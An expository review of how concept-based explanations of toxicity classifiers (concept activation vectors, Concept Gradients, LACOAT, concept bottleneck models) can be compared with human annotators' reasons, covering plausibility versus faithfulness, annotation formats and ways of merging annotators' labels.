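# Measuring whether concept-based explanations match human annotators' reasons for labelling text as toxic

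## Toxicity labels, concepts, and two standards for an explanation

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a piece of text, usually a single comment, is rude, hateful or otherwise harmful. Social networks and news sites use such classifiers to sort comments for removal or human review. Developers of language models use them to filter training data and to grade what their models write. Researchers have built methods for explaining the output of these classifiers, and one family of methods uses terms such as "insult" or "threat". Whether these explanations match people's reasons for calling a text toxic is an empirical question, and asking it properly requires carefully defined terms.

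### What a toxicity classifier returns

The best-known classifier is Perspective API, an online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered for free since 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive somebody out of the conversation. Perspective can also return separate scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. The service's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its vocabulary will probably stay in use longer, since Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective.

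Someone has to pick a threshold to turn a score into a label. A comment that scores 0.84 counts as toxic with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 0.9. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's score corresponds neither to agreement among annotators (the people who label texts for a dataset) nor to how severe or how common the harm is, so a score of 0.84 does not mean that 84 in 100 readers would object.

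Other classifiers return the label directly. For instance, a researcher can ask a general-purpose language model whether a comment is toxic. One prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives a definition very close to Jigsaw's, then the comment, and asks the model to answer A for yes or B for no. A second version adds the earlier comment in the thread and asks the model to judge only the reply.

A **toxicity label** is a judgement, by a person or a model, that a text is rude, hateful or otherwise harmful under a given definition. These definitions differ. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) quotes Perspective's definition but adopts another, under which toxicity covers hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment, with no condition about people leaving a discussion. The definition annotators receive can also differ from the published one. Jigsaw's public wording requires a comment to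 be both rude and likely to drive people away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, its annotation scheme requires only one of the two. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, observe that the same utterance can be labelled "toxic" in one dataset and "non-toxic" in another without anyone being inconsistent.

Berezin and colleagues go further and treat toxicity as a property of an event rather than of a text. The event consists of a text, a context and an audience, and it is toxic when the audience perceives a breach of its norms and suffers stress as a result. Most existing classifiers compute *y* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is an isolated text and *y* is a label or score. An explanation of such a classifier describes *f*, whose output can depend on the speaker, the addressee or the history between them only if *x* includes that information.

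### Who wants the reasons

On a large platform, automatic systems typically remove what they flag with high confidence and pass the rest to human moderators. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves et al., 2024) describes the work of these moderators, who also judge posts that other users report and appeals from users who think the system was wrong. A moderator looking at a flagged comment may wonder whether one word, such as "stupid", was enough to trigger the flag. *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection* (Garg, Singh et al., 2025) uses this example and adds that a moderator might also ask whether the output would change if the classifier had the information that the comment criticises toxic behaviour and does not promote it.

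Users whose comments are removed have a more personal interest. Platforms often give them a vague ground ("violated terms of service") or none, and *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) describes the frustration of people who no longer know what they may post. In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act now obliges hosting services to send users a "statement of reasons" whenever they remove or restrict access to those users' content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its database of these statements lists the type of restriction, the grounds, and the facts and circumstances among the required contents, which are meant to help users understand and potentially challenge a decision. According to *European Commission Publishes Interactive Summary of Platform Content Moderation Data* (2024), a notice from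 the American privacy organisation EPIC, the statements that platforms file must also disclose whether the content was detected automatically and whether the decision was automated.

These people do not all need the same thing. A moderator deciding whether a comment breaks the rules can use any good reason for or against, wherever it comes from. A user contesting an automated removal and an engineer who suspects that the classifier makes mistakes on a dialect both want to know what the classifier responded to. A plausible reason that did not affect the score would mislead them.

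### Explanations by words and by concepts

The simplest kind of explanation is a **highlighted span**, the words that an annotator or a method marks as the basis for a label. (Many papers call this a rationale.) In the sentence "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here", for example, a method might mark "worthless". *ToxCCIn* (2021) builds a classifier around this idea, on the assumption that a post is at least as toxic as its most toxic span. The model gives each of the *n* words or word-pieces a toxicity score *s*, and the post's score is the largest of these, max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ). The highest-scoring words also serve as the explanation.

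This works less well where no particular word is toxic. The *ToxCCIn* paper acknowledges that sarcasm and metaphor can convey toxicity more subtly. Researchers call the general case implicit abuse, which *Understanding Abuse* (2017) describes as language that does not immediately imply or denote abuse. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives this example: "Someone of your background must find this task challenging." A method could highlight "your background", and many readers would see the point, but they would have to work out for themselves what is wrong with those two words, which are harmless in most sentences. Calabrese and colleagues note that some researchers studying implicit hate have stopped using spans and instead written out what the post implies.

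Studies draw the line between explicit and implicit abuse differently. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) uses a keyword rule, under which abuse is implicit if it contains no slur or profanity. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022), which studies abuse during the COVID-19 pandemic, classes a text as explicit if its profanity, insult or rudeness is recognisable without general knowledge about the pandemic. It classes "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus" as implicit. The keyword rule would also make "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" implicit, because it contains no slur or profanity, but the 2025 taxonomy uses that sentence as its model of explicit abuse.

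A **concept** is a property of a text that people can name, such as "insult" or "threat", as opposed to a single word. The idea came to toxicity research largely from work on images, where an explanation can be a map of the pixels that mattered to a model. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) argue in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that such a map may not be "the right level of abstraction" for people, who tend to think in groups of similar examples. For example, stripes are a better reason for calling an animal a zebra than a list of pixels. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) applies concept-based explanations to a toxicity classifier and repeats an earlier requirement that a concept be meaningful, coherent and important for the task.

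A **concept-based explanation** accounts for a model's output by naming concepts and usually scoring their importance. Researchers choose the concepts. Garg and colleagues take theirs from Civil Comments, a public dataset of more than 1.8 million online comments scored for obscenity, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit content. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) uses adjectives that social scientists helped select. Its system is a **concept bottleneck model**, a classifier that first scores a set of named concepts and then predicts the label from those scores. Other methods look for concepts inside classifiers that weren't designed to use them.

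Some of these explanations describe a classifier's behaviour over thousands of texts, for example by estimating how much "threat" matters to the toxic class. But annotators give reasons for one comment at a time. The natural counterpart to an annotator's reason is the **cited concept**, a concept that an explanation gives as a reason for a particular toxicity label.

Concept names seem more clearly defined than they are. Hartmann and colleagues criticize Jigsaw for giving each of Perspective's attributes a one-sentence definition, without distinguishing the attributes from one another or explaining how they relate to toxicity. A slight on somebody's origins could count as an identity attack, an insult, or both, so two people can see the same fault in a comment and choose different labels.

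### One comment, three annotators and a classifier

The following comment is an invention, as are the annotators and the classifier's output. It appears under a news story about a city's finance office:

> It's nice to see that Amira wrote the report herself. People from her country usually need someone to check the numbers.

The comment contains no offensive word, but three annotators label it toxic. Each gives a reason by ticking any number of concepts on the Civil Comments list (obscene, threat, insult, identity attack, sexually explicit), highlighting words, and writing a sentence. An **annotator's reason** is what a person gives, in any of these forms, as the ground for their own toxicity label. The classifier scores the comment 0.84, above its threshold of 0.5, and so also labels it toxic. A concept-based explanation of the classifier's label cites two concepts from the same list.

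| | Concepts ticked or cited | Highlighted span | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | identity attack | "People from her country" | "A stereotype about where she comes from." |
| Annotator 2 | insult | "wrote the report herself" | "Fake praise. It talks down to her." |
| Annotator 3 | identity attack, insult | the whole second sentence | "Implies she can't do maths because she's foreign." |
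| Classifier | identity attack, threat | none | none |

The three annotators agree on the label but disagree, at least on paper, about the reason. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this is common in the labelling of hateful language. "The human reason" for a label is therefore often several reasons. The classifier's explanation includes "identity attack", which two of the annotators ticked, and "threat", which none of them did. It leaves out "insult", which two of them ticked.

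### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that asking whether an explanation is good conflates two standards that researchers should keep separate. **Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation is to people. **Faithfulness** is how accurately it reflects the model's "true reasoning process", meaning what the model relied on to reach its output. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to be useful simplifies the model and will be inaccurate for some inputs.

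Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the label is right. If a classifier flags a harmless comment for a silly reason, a faithful explanation gives that reason.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, that writes a sentence to accompany each of the model's decisions. For the comment about Amira, it might write "This comment suggests that people from her country are bad with numbers", and all three annotators would probably accept that. If the classifier's score came entirely from the name "Amira", because comments with similar names were mostly toxic in its training data, the sentence would be just as convincing but wrong about why the classifier gave that score.

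Conversely, if the classifier relied on foreign-sounding names, an explanation that cited "contains a foreign-sounding name" would be faithful, but hardly anyone would accept it as a reason for calling the comment toxic. Real classifiers have had similar faults. Hartmann and colleagues recall that an early version of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" because they named an identity. That explains the scores accurately, but it is a poor reason to label the sentences toxic.

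### Two ways of asking people

Researchers have two ways to assess how well the concepts an explanation cites match human reasons, and papers often report either one as plausibility.

One way to evaluate an explanation is to show it to people and ask them to judge it. Participants might see the comment about Amira with its toxicity label and the concepts "identity attack" and "threat", then say how well each concept accounts for the label. In a variant called forward simulation, participants don't see the model's label and have to predict it from the text and the explanation. *UNIREX* (2021), which presents a general method for extracting highlighted spans from language models, used both forms in its user studies, with five annotators per study and 50 test sentences from a sentiment dataset.

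The alternative is to collect reasons from people who have not seen the explanation and measure how closely the cited concepts match those reasons. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) does this with highlighted spans, treating the human annotations as the ground truth. It reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of **chance-corrected agreement**, meaning agreement beyond what two sources would reach by chance given how often each uses a category. Muscato and colleagues likewise define plausibility as the alignment between a model's highlighted spans and those of human annotators. Concepts can be compared in the same way if the annotators and the explanation use a common list, as in the table.

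A comparison and a questionnaire can produce different results for the same explanation. Annotator 2 ticked only "insult", so her reason does not overlap with the classifier's cited concepts. If a questionnaire had shown her "identity attack", she might well have agreed that it applied, because people accept many reasons that they would not have come up with themselves. Participants who rate only the concepts they are shown also have no chance to point out that "insult" is missing, an omission that a comparison detects.

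An explanation is hard to compare with annotators' reasons when the classifier and the annotators disagree about the label. *UNIREX* cites this problem as its reason for adding a user study, since the human highlights in a dataset support the correct label and the model may have predicted another. If the three annotators had found the comment about Amira harmless, they would have had no reasons for a toxic label to compare with "identity attack" and "threat". Researchers could still use a questionnaire to ask them whether those concepts make sense of the classifier's label.

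## How a toxicity classifier's concepts are extracted

The classifier returned only the number 0.84 for the comment about Amira, so a separate procedure has to supply the concepts in the explanation, "identity attack" and "threat". Researchers can choose concepts and look for them inside a trained classifier, using concept activation vectors or Concept Gradients. They can also group the classifier's internal representations and see which concepts emerge, as in Latent Concept Attribution, or build a concept bottleneck model instead.

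These procedures return scores or clusters, which a researcher has to turn into a list comparable to the reasons an annotator ticks. An annotator who ticks "insult" claims both that the comment contains an insult and that the insult is a reason to call it toxic. A high concept score is often evidence only that the concept is present in the text, or only that the classifier used it.

### Concept activation vectors

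A neural network converts a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it computes a score. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to a concept. Been Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018.

To find the vector for "insult", researchers collect comments that contain insults and comments that don't. They run both sets through the classifier and record the activations at one layer. They then train a linear probe, a simple model that separates the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The vector *v* is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the insults.

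A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about insults. It doesn't show that this information affects the toxicity score, so the method has another step. Let *f*(*x*) be the toxicity score of comment *x*, and let the gradient ∇*f*(*x*) be the list of rates at which the score changes as each activation changes. Garg and colleagues, who use CAVs as a baseline, calculate the concept's relevance to one comment as

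CAV(*x*) = ∇*f*(*x*) · *v* / ‖*v*‖

This is a directional derivative, the rate at which the toxicity score changes as the comment's activations move towards "insult". A positive value means that a small step in that direction would raise the score.

The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of texts in a class for which this derivative is positive. If the derivative for "insult" is positive for 870 of 1,000 toxic comments, the TCAV score is 0.87. Researchers who want to compare the classifier with an annotator's reason for labelling a particular comment need the derivative for that comment instead.

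Even then, a positive derivative doesn't mean that the concept is in the text. Almost any comment would become more toxic with an insult added, so "Lovely weather today" could have a positive derivative for "insult".

The method also assumes that a flat boundary can separate texts with the concept from texts without it. Garg and colleagues doubt this for toxicity. When they predicted the five Civil Comments concepts, a linear model averaged 81.84% accuracy and a neural network averaged 89.62%. The gap supports their view, although accuracy can be misleadingly high for rare concepts. Only 15% of their training comments count as threats, so a model that never predicted "threat" would be correct for about 85% of them.

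### Concept Gradients

Concept Gradients replace the linear probe with a second neural network. Garg and colleagues first trained a toxicity classifier, *f*, by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on 36,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic. They then made a concept model, *g*, to predict the five concepts. They started from the classifier's weights and retrained only the last layer, so that the two models would process a comment in similar ways.

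For each comment and concept, they compute

CG(*x*) = ∇*g*(*x*)† ∇*f*(*x*)

where † marks the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, a substitute for division when the thing to divide by is a vector or matrix. For a single concept the formula reduces to

CG(*x*) = ∇*g*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*) / ‖∇*g*(*x*)‖²

Suppose a model had only two activations, with ∇*f* = (0.3, 0.4) for toxicity and ∇*g* = (0, 2) for "insult". The dot product is 0.8 and the squared length of ∇*g* is 4, so the Concept Gradient is 0.2. A small step that raised the insult score by 0.01 would raise the toxicity score by about 0.002. The Concept Gradient is again a signed score for one comment.

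Garg and colleagues calculate each concept's gradient separately, because a joint calculation performed worse. They suspect that correlations between the concepts reduced the importance of each one in the joint calculation. But if insults and obscenities usually occur together, separate calculation can give both a high score even when the classifier responds to only one of them.

The paper defines MeanCG, its score for a whole class of comments, as the mean of the absolute scores. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling out, but removes their direction. Suppose "insult" scores 0.4, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2 on four comments, while "threat" scores −0.4, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.2. Both have a mean absolute score of 0.25, even though "threat" lowered the toxicity score every time. TCAV, which uses the fraction of positive scores, would give 0.75 for "insult" and 0 for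 "threat". MeanCG can therefore show that a concept matters to a classifier, but not whether the concept pushes towards the toxic label, as a reason for that label must.

The paper's results include negative values under the name MeanCG. A mean of absolute values can't be negative, so these are presumably ordinary signed means. For toxic comments that the classifier labelled correctly, they are:

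| Concept | Concept Gradients | Concept activation vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.0913 | 0.0794 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.0545 | 0.111 |
| Obscene | 0.0457 | 0.0484 |
| Identity attack | 0.0456 | 0.0242 |
| Threat | 0.0301 | 0.0287 |

The two columns use different units, so only the rankings are comparable. For the same classifier and comments, "insult" ranks first with one method and "sexually explicit" ranks first with the other.

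The accuracy of the concept model also limits how good a Concept Gradient can be. Garg and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). The concept model's F1 is 0.93 for sexually explicit content, 0.84 for obscenity and 0.76 for insults, but only 0.61 for both threats and identity attacks. It misses nearly half of the comments in each of these last two categories, so its gradient for threats, for example, may carry little information about threats.

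Some of the concept names may also be wrong. In the detailed test results, 29% of comments count as sexually explicit, but in the training data only 11% do, and 29% are identity attacks. Some example comments also don't seem to fit their concepts. "Seems a bit early for a gay pride parade?" scores high for "sexually explicit", and "We used to hang horse thieves" scores high for "identity attack". Either the concept model learned something other than what its labels describe, or the paper switches some of the names. If it switches them, the 0.61 for identity attacks may belong to another concept, and a comparison with annotators would include disagreements caused by the wrong names.

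The paper counts a comment as toxic if its toxicity value is above 0.5, but as an insult if its insult value is above 0. Civil Comments bases these values on the share of annotators who chose each category, so one annotator can be enough to make a comment an insult. By this standard, 49% of the training comments are insults. The concept model therefore learns to predict whether at least one annotator saw an insult, rather than whether most did.

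### Latent Concept Attribution

With both methods, researchers can find only the concepts they thought to look for. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) instead take concepts from how a classifier organises its training data. Their method, Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT), explains one text at a time. They applied it to four tasks, including toxicity classification with a Jigsaw dataset.

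LACOAT first collects the classifier's representation of each word in the training texts. These representations depend on context, so "trump" has a different one as a verb than as a surname. The method uses up to 20 occurrences of each word and leaves out words that appear fewer than five times. It also includes a special marker whose representation stands for the whole text. A clustering algorithm then groups similar representations into clusters, 600 in the case of toxicity. Each cluster is a "latent concept", identified at this stage only by a number and a list of members.

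When a new comment arrives, LACOAT has to find the parts of it that mattered to the label. It uses integrated gradients, which compare the comment with a blank input. For each input value *x*ᵢ, with the blank input written as *x*′, the attribution is

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

The method moves from the blank input to the real one in small steps (500 in this study), averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in the input. LACOAT then selects words from the highest score down until they account for at least half of the total attribution. If "country" accounted for 30% and "someone" for 22%, it would keep those two and drop the rest.

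A logistic regression model then assigns each remaining representation to one of the training clusters. In a test on film reviews with the language model BERT, the regression model assigned 68% of last-layer representations to the correct cluster, and the correct cluster was among its top five predictions for 94%. Finally, ChatGPT receives the new text with examples from the cluster and writes a short summary of what they have in common. Yu and colleagues don't include the classifier's label in the prompt. When they did, ChatGPT wrote an explanation that fitted the label even when the label was wrong.

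The output is a cluster and a one- or two-sentence description. For the comment about Amira, the cluster might contain other comments that belittle foreigners' abilities, which would match "identity attack" well. But it might equally contain all kinds of comments about people's countries of origin. A summary such as "these sentences mention nationality" would then identify the topic but not what is wrong with the comment.

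The classifier also may not have used the cluster. Integrated gradients assign importance to a word, or to the marker for the whole text, and the cluster inherits that importance. "Country" may have raised the toxicity score because of a feature it doesn't share with the rest of its cluster. Yu and colleagues check this separately by subtracting the cluster's average representation and seeing whether the label changes.

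### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model calculates a score for each of its concepts before it predicts a label, so no second procedure is needed to find them. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues developed the Speech Concept Bottleneck Model (SCBM) for hateful, offensive and counter speech (replies that oppose hate). It has well over 100 concepts, all adjectives or short descriptions, such as "derogatory", "threatening" and "conciliatory".

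To score a text, SCBM asks a Llama language model whether each adjective describes it. It doesn't use the answer itself. It takes the probability that the answer starts with "yes", adding together variants such as "Yes" and "YES":

*v*ⱼ = P("yes" | text, adjective *j*)

Because there is no random sampling, the same text always gets the same scores. The list of scores, *v*, then passes through a "relevance gate":

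*z* = sigmoid(*Wv*) ⊙ *v*

Here *W* is a matrix of learned weights, the sigmoid function produces a number between 0 and 1 for each adjective, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. If "derogatory" has a score of 0.9 and a gate value of 0.8, its gated score is 0.72. A small neural network then calculates the label from the gated scores.

SCBM explains one text by listing the adjectives with the highest gated scores. It explains a whole class by averaging these scores over the training texts in that class.

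These adjective weights are easy to misread because the gate can only reduce a score, so the top of the list always consists of adjectives that Llama considers a good description of the text. A text might count as hateful partly because its score for "respectful" is very low, but "respectful" would never appear in its explanation. The network after the gate can also use a high score as evidence for a label, as evidence against it, or hardly at all. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues show the top ten adjectives for three Reddit comments, one labelled counter speech, one hate speech and one neutral. "Exclusionary" is on all three lists, so we can't learn much from its presence about why a comment got its label.

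The training method also changes the list. The researchers trained a second version with a penalty for adjectives that score highly in more than one class, which makes explanations shorter and more distinctive. On the Reddit data the two versions perform about equally well, with F1 scores averaged over the three classes of 0.581 without the penalty and 0.574 with it. Yet their lists of the eight most relevant adjectives for hate speech share no words. One starts with "disrespectful" and "vile", the other with "hateful" and "passive-aggressive". Many of these words are near-synonyms, so the difference may be smaller than it looks, but a word-for-word comparison with annotators' reasons would treat the two lists as different explanations.

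*Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) adds highlighted spans to this kind of model. Its system, CLARITY, selects a continuous span of the text, turns it into a vector of concept scores between 0 and 1, and predicts the label from those scores. A concept counts as active if its score is above a chosen threshold. For the comment about Amira, CLARITY might select "People from her country" and then activate a concept. Researchers could compare the span and the concept with the annotators' highlights and ticks.

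So far this is only a possibility, because the experiments cover reviews, news topics and encyclopaedia categories, but not toxicity data. CLARITY's concepts also have numbers instead of names. The system learns them without concept labels, so someone would have to study the texts that activate "Concept_12" to decide what it means. Some concepts may be impossible to interpret this way. In one analysis, Bailleux and colleagues found that the ten most active concepts were active in exactly the same 20 examples, which makes them equivalent to a single concept when explaining a label.

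### Presence and use

The basic SCBM has to label a text using its concepts, because information about the text can reach the final network only through the adjective scores. An extended version also gives the network a standard language-model representation of the text, and CLARITY has an optional connection that does something similar. With these additions, a label can depend on information that the concept scores leave out.

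Even the basic version doesn't show what the concept scores depend on. Llama could give the comment about Amira a score of 0.9 for "xenophobic" because of the stereotype in the second sentence or because of the name "Amira". In either case, the label would depend on the "xenophobic" score. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't make large language models transparent. They also describe an abusive reply for which "sexist" and "gender discriminatory" were among the top adjectives, although these words described the post it replied to. The label may well have depended on the "sexist" score, even though the concept wasn't present in the reply.

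Gradient methods have the opposite weakness. Garg and colleagues rank concepts by CG(*x*) alone, which estimates how the toxicity score would respond if there were more of a concept. The ranking leaves out the concept model's score, *g*(*x*), which estimates whether the concept is present. Garg and colleagues warn that their method is only suitable for concepts already known to influence the classifier, and that researchers should check this influence independently.

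Researchers who want to imitate an annotator's tick could require both a concept model score above, say, 0.5 and a positive Concept Gradient. That would remove "insult" from the explanation of "Lovely weather today", but it could also hide a fault. If the classifier responds to something that resembles a threat in a comment without one, an engineer would want to know about the misplaced "threat".

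### From scores to a list of cited concepts

The methods require different amounts of work before their output can be compared with human reasons:

| Method | Output for one text | What researchers must do to get a list |
|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vectors | A signed score per concept | Choose a threshold or a number of top concepts |
| Concept Gradients | A signed score per concept (unsigned if they take absolute values) | Keep the sign, then choose a threshold or a number of top concepts |
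| LACOAT | One or more clusters, with a written summary | Match each cluster or summary to a named concept |
| SCBM | A gated score per adjective | Rank the adjectives and match them to the annotators' concepts |
| CLARITY | A highlighted span and a score per numbered concept | Choose a threshold and name the concepts |

The rule for choosing which concepts to list can matter as much as the scores. Suppose Concept Gradients gave the comment about Amira these scores: identity attack 0.09, threat 0.05, insult 0.01, obscene −0.02 and sexually explicit −0.06. Taking the two highest scores would produce the explanation from the earlier example, "identity attack" and "threat". Taking every positive score would add "insult", which two of the annotators ticked. Taking the two largest absolute scores would produce "identity attack" and "sexually explicit", even though "sexually explicit" lowered the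 toxicity score.

Selecting a fixed number of concepts means citing two even if only one mattered, while a threshold may select none or all five. A gradient threshold can also miss concepts in the comments with the highest toxicity scores. If *f* is a probability from a sigmoid function, its gradient contains the factor *f*(1 − *f*), which is 0.13 for a comment that scores 0.84 but only 0.01 for one that scores 0.99. All else being equal, "insult" would get a much lower gradient score in the second comment, and might fall below the threshold, just because the toxicity score is close to 1. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using the classifier's raw output before the sigmoid, or by ranking concepts within each comment.

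Adjectives and clusters also need translating. When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues averaged Llama's scores for 100 offensive German posts, the top ten adjectives included "pejorative", "derogatory", "degrading" and "devaluing". All four would probably become "insult" on the Civil Comments list, so a list of several adjectives may contain only one concept. Adding up the scores of each concept's adjectives favours concepts with many synonyms. Using the highest score for each concept avoids this, but gives a single badly scored adjective more influence.

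With LACOAT, the person who names the clusters can also affect the result. Someone who has read the comment about Amira may call its cluster "identity attack" because they see one in the comment, even if the cluster is only about nationality. Naming all 600 clusters in advance, from their training examples alone, is safer. Thresholds and the number of top concepts should also be fixed before anyone looks at the annotators' reasons, or chosen on a separate set of comments. Otherwise researchers could try different rules until the explanation matched, and the reported agreement would partly reflect their choice of rule.

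## How annotators' reasons are collected and how far annotators agree

Researchers who compare an explanation with annotators' reasons have to decide how to collect those reasons and what to do when annotators give different ones. Both decisions can change the result even if the classifier stays the same.

### Ticks, highlights and sentences

Reasons that annotators tick on a form are the easiest to compare with the concepts an explanation cites, because both can use the same list. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) used a typical form to collect new ratings for part of Civil Comments. Annotators rated toxicity on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and rated identity attack, insult, profanity and threat each on a three-point scale.

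An annotator who marks "insult" on this form reports only that the comment contains an insult, not that the insult is why she called the comment toxic. She can even mark "insult" and "not toxic" together. Researchers who treat these marks as reasons assume a connection that the annotators did not state.

The categories also overlap. The form defines an insult as an "insulting, inflammatory, or negative comment towards a person or a group of people", which covers nearly every identity attack. Annotator 1, who ticked only "identity attack" for the comment about Amira, may also have considered it an insult.

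A form that allows only one category would turn this overlap into disagreement. Annotator 3, who ticked both "identity attack" and "insult", would have to drop one, and would then agree fully with one colleague and not at all with the other. Letting annotators tick several categories avoids this, but some then tick every category that applies while others tick only the main one.

In HateXplain, a dataset of online posts, three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted words to justify the label. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked at posts that some annotators labelled hate speech and the rest labelled offensive. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. This ratio averaged 0.586 for pairs with different labels and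 0.568 for pairs with the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. On these posts, then, the highlights show where annotators saw harm but give little indication of which kind.

Of these formats, only sentences let people give a reason that the researchers didn't anticipate. In a pilot study reported in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is toxic. Two coders sorted the 79 usable answers into five themes, and one answer could have several. About 60% of answers mentioned insults or demeaning language, a third mentioned identity attacks or hate speech, 19% profanity, and 16% threats. Around a tenth mentioned comments that are off-topic or not constructive,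 which is not a Civil Comments category. 19–20% of answers fit none of the five themes.

People with these other criteria would have to leave the boxes empty or tick the closest one on a form with a fixed list. An "other" box with space for a sentence would capture some of their reasons. We can't tell from the pilot how many, because participants described their criteria in general and didn't explain a label for a particular comment. Some of the unclassified answers may also have been too vague to be useful.

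Reasons written as sentences take annotators more time, and somebody has to decide whether "It talks down to her" counts as "insult". The coders in the pilot agreed very well (Cohen's kappa of at least 0.9), but they had only five broad themes to choose from.

### Structured questions

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) combine all of these formats in one questionnaire. They collected Reddit comments in six languages about major events such as the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. For each language, three annotators read comments in their original threads and together labelled just under 3,000.

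Annotators first decide whether a comment might be toxic and whether it is a reasoned reply to the previous comment. If they answer no to both, they move on to the next comment. They also stop if the comment is toxic only because of slurs, name-calling or other inappropriate words, or if they can't identify anything toxic that it implies.

Otherwise, they write the main toxic implication in their own words. They then say whom it is about, whether it concerns a situation, a quality or a behaviour, and whether it is negative, neutral or positive. They also highlight the corresponding words. The software turns these answers into a short sentence, such as "Belgian police has negative behavior", and the annotators judge whether the comment's author seems to believe, want or intend it.

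For the comment about Amira, an annotator might write "People from her country can't do maths", highlight "People from her country", and choose a negative quality that the author believes in. Researchers can later translate such answers into ordinary categories. For instance, they can count an answer as a threat if it describes an intention to put a person or group in a negative situation in the future. Annotators don't need to see the word "threat", so it matters less if they understand it differently.

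However, the questionnaire records only one implication per comment. Annotator 2 objected to the fake praise of Amira, while Annotator 1 objected to the stereotype about her country. Both could be right, but their answers would differ because each would have to choose one main implication. The early exits also lose information, because annotators skip the detailed questions when an insult consists only of name-calling.

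Klu and Sethi (2023) used a simpler version of the same design in *TIDE*. They asked annotators about identity attacks only if the annotators had rated the comment as toxic or were unsure. An empty "identity attack" field can therefore mean either that the annotator found no identity attack or that she was never asked.

The order of the questions might also affect the answers. Someone who has just called a comment toxic may look harder for a fault to justify the label, and someone who has just marked an insult may be more likely to call the comment toxic. Neither study varied the order, so their data can't show how large these effects are.

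An option for reasons that don't fit any category matters less when the categories are broad. ToxiREX annotators could mark an implication as non-specific, unclear or absent, and in English they did so for 15 of 357 implications (about 4%), far below the 19–20% in the pilot study by Kumar and colleagues. But almost any criticism of a person fits ToxiREX's categories of situation, quality or behaviour, and annotators who couldn't identify an implication had already left the questionnaire.

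### Combining several people's reasons

Most comparisons need a single reference answer for each comment, so researchers merge the annotators' answers. Garg and colleagues, for example, label a comment toxic only if a majority of annotators do, but assign it a concept such as "insult" if at least one annotator ticks that concept.

The one-tick rule makes the reference depend on the number of annotators. Suppose each annotator independently ticks "threat" by mistake on 5% of harmless comments. With three annotators, the chance that at least one makes this mistake on a given harmless comment is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With ten annotators, it is 40%. An explanation that cites "threat" too often would therefore seem to improve with more annotators.

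Using two different rules also means that a comment's label and the reasons for it can come from different annotators. For example, the only tick for "insult" may come from someone in the minority who didn't find the comment toxic.

A majority rule for the concepts has the opposite fault, because it can leave a toxic comment with no recorded reason. If three annotators call a comment toxic and one ticks "insult", one "threat" and one "identity attack", no concept has a majority. For the comment about Amira, the rule gives "identity attack" and "insult", each ticked by two annotators, but only Annotator 3 ticked both. Researchers can instead keep the share of annotators who ticked each concept (two thirds, two thirds, and zero for "threat"), but the shares don't show who ticked what. To see that, researchers need the individual answers, which Goyal and colleagues published for all 382,500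 of their annotations.

Merging "hate speech" and "offensive" into a single "toxic" label can also hide disagreement about the kind of harm. Muhumuza and colleagues found that annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the HateXplain test set, and that in 405 of these (42.6%) every annotator chose either "hate speech" or "offensive". If the only options had been "toxic" and "not toxic", the annotators would probably have appeared to agree on those 405 posts. A majority vote keeps the two categories separate but gives a 2–1 split the same label as a 3–0 vote.

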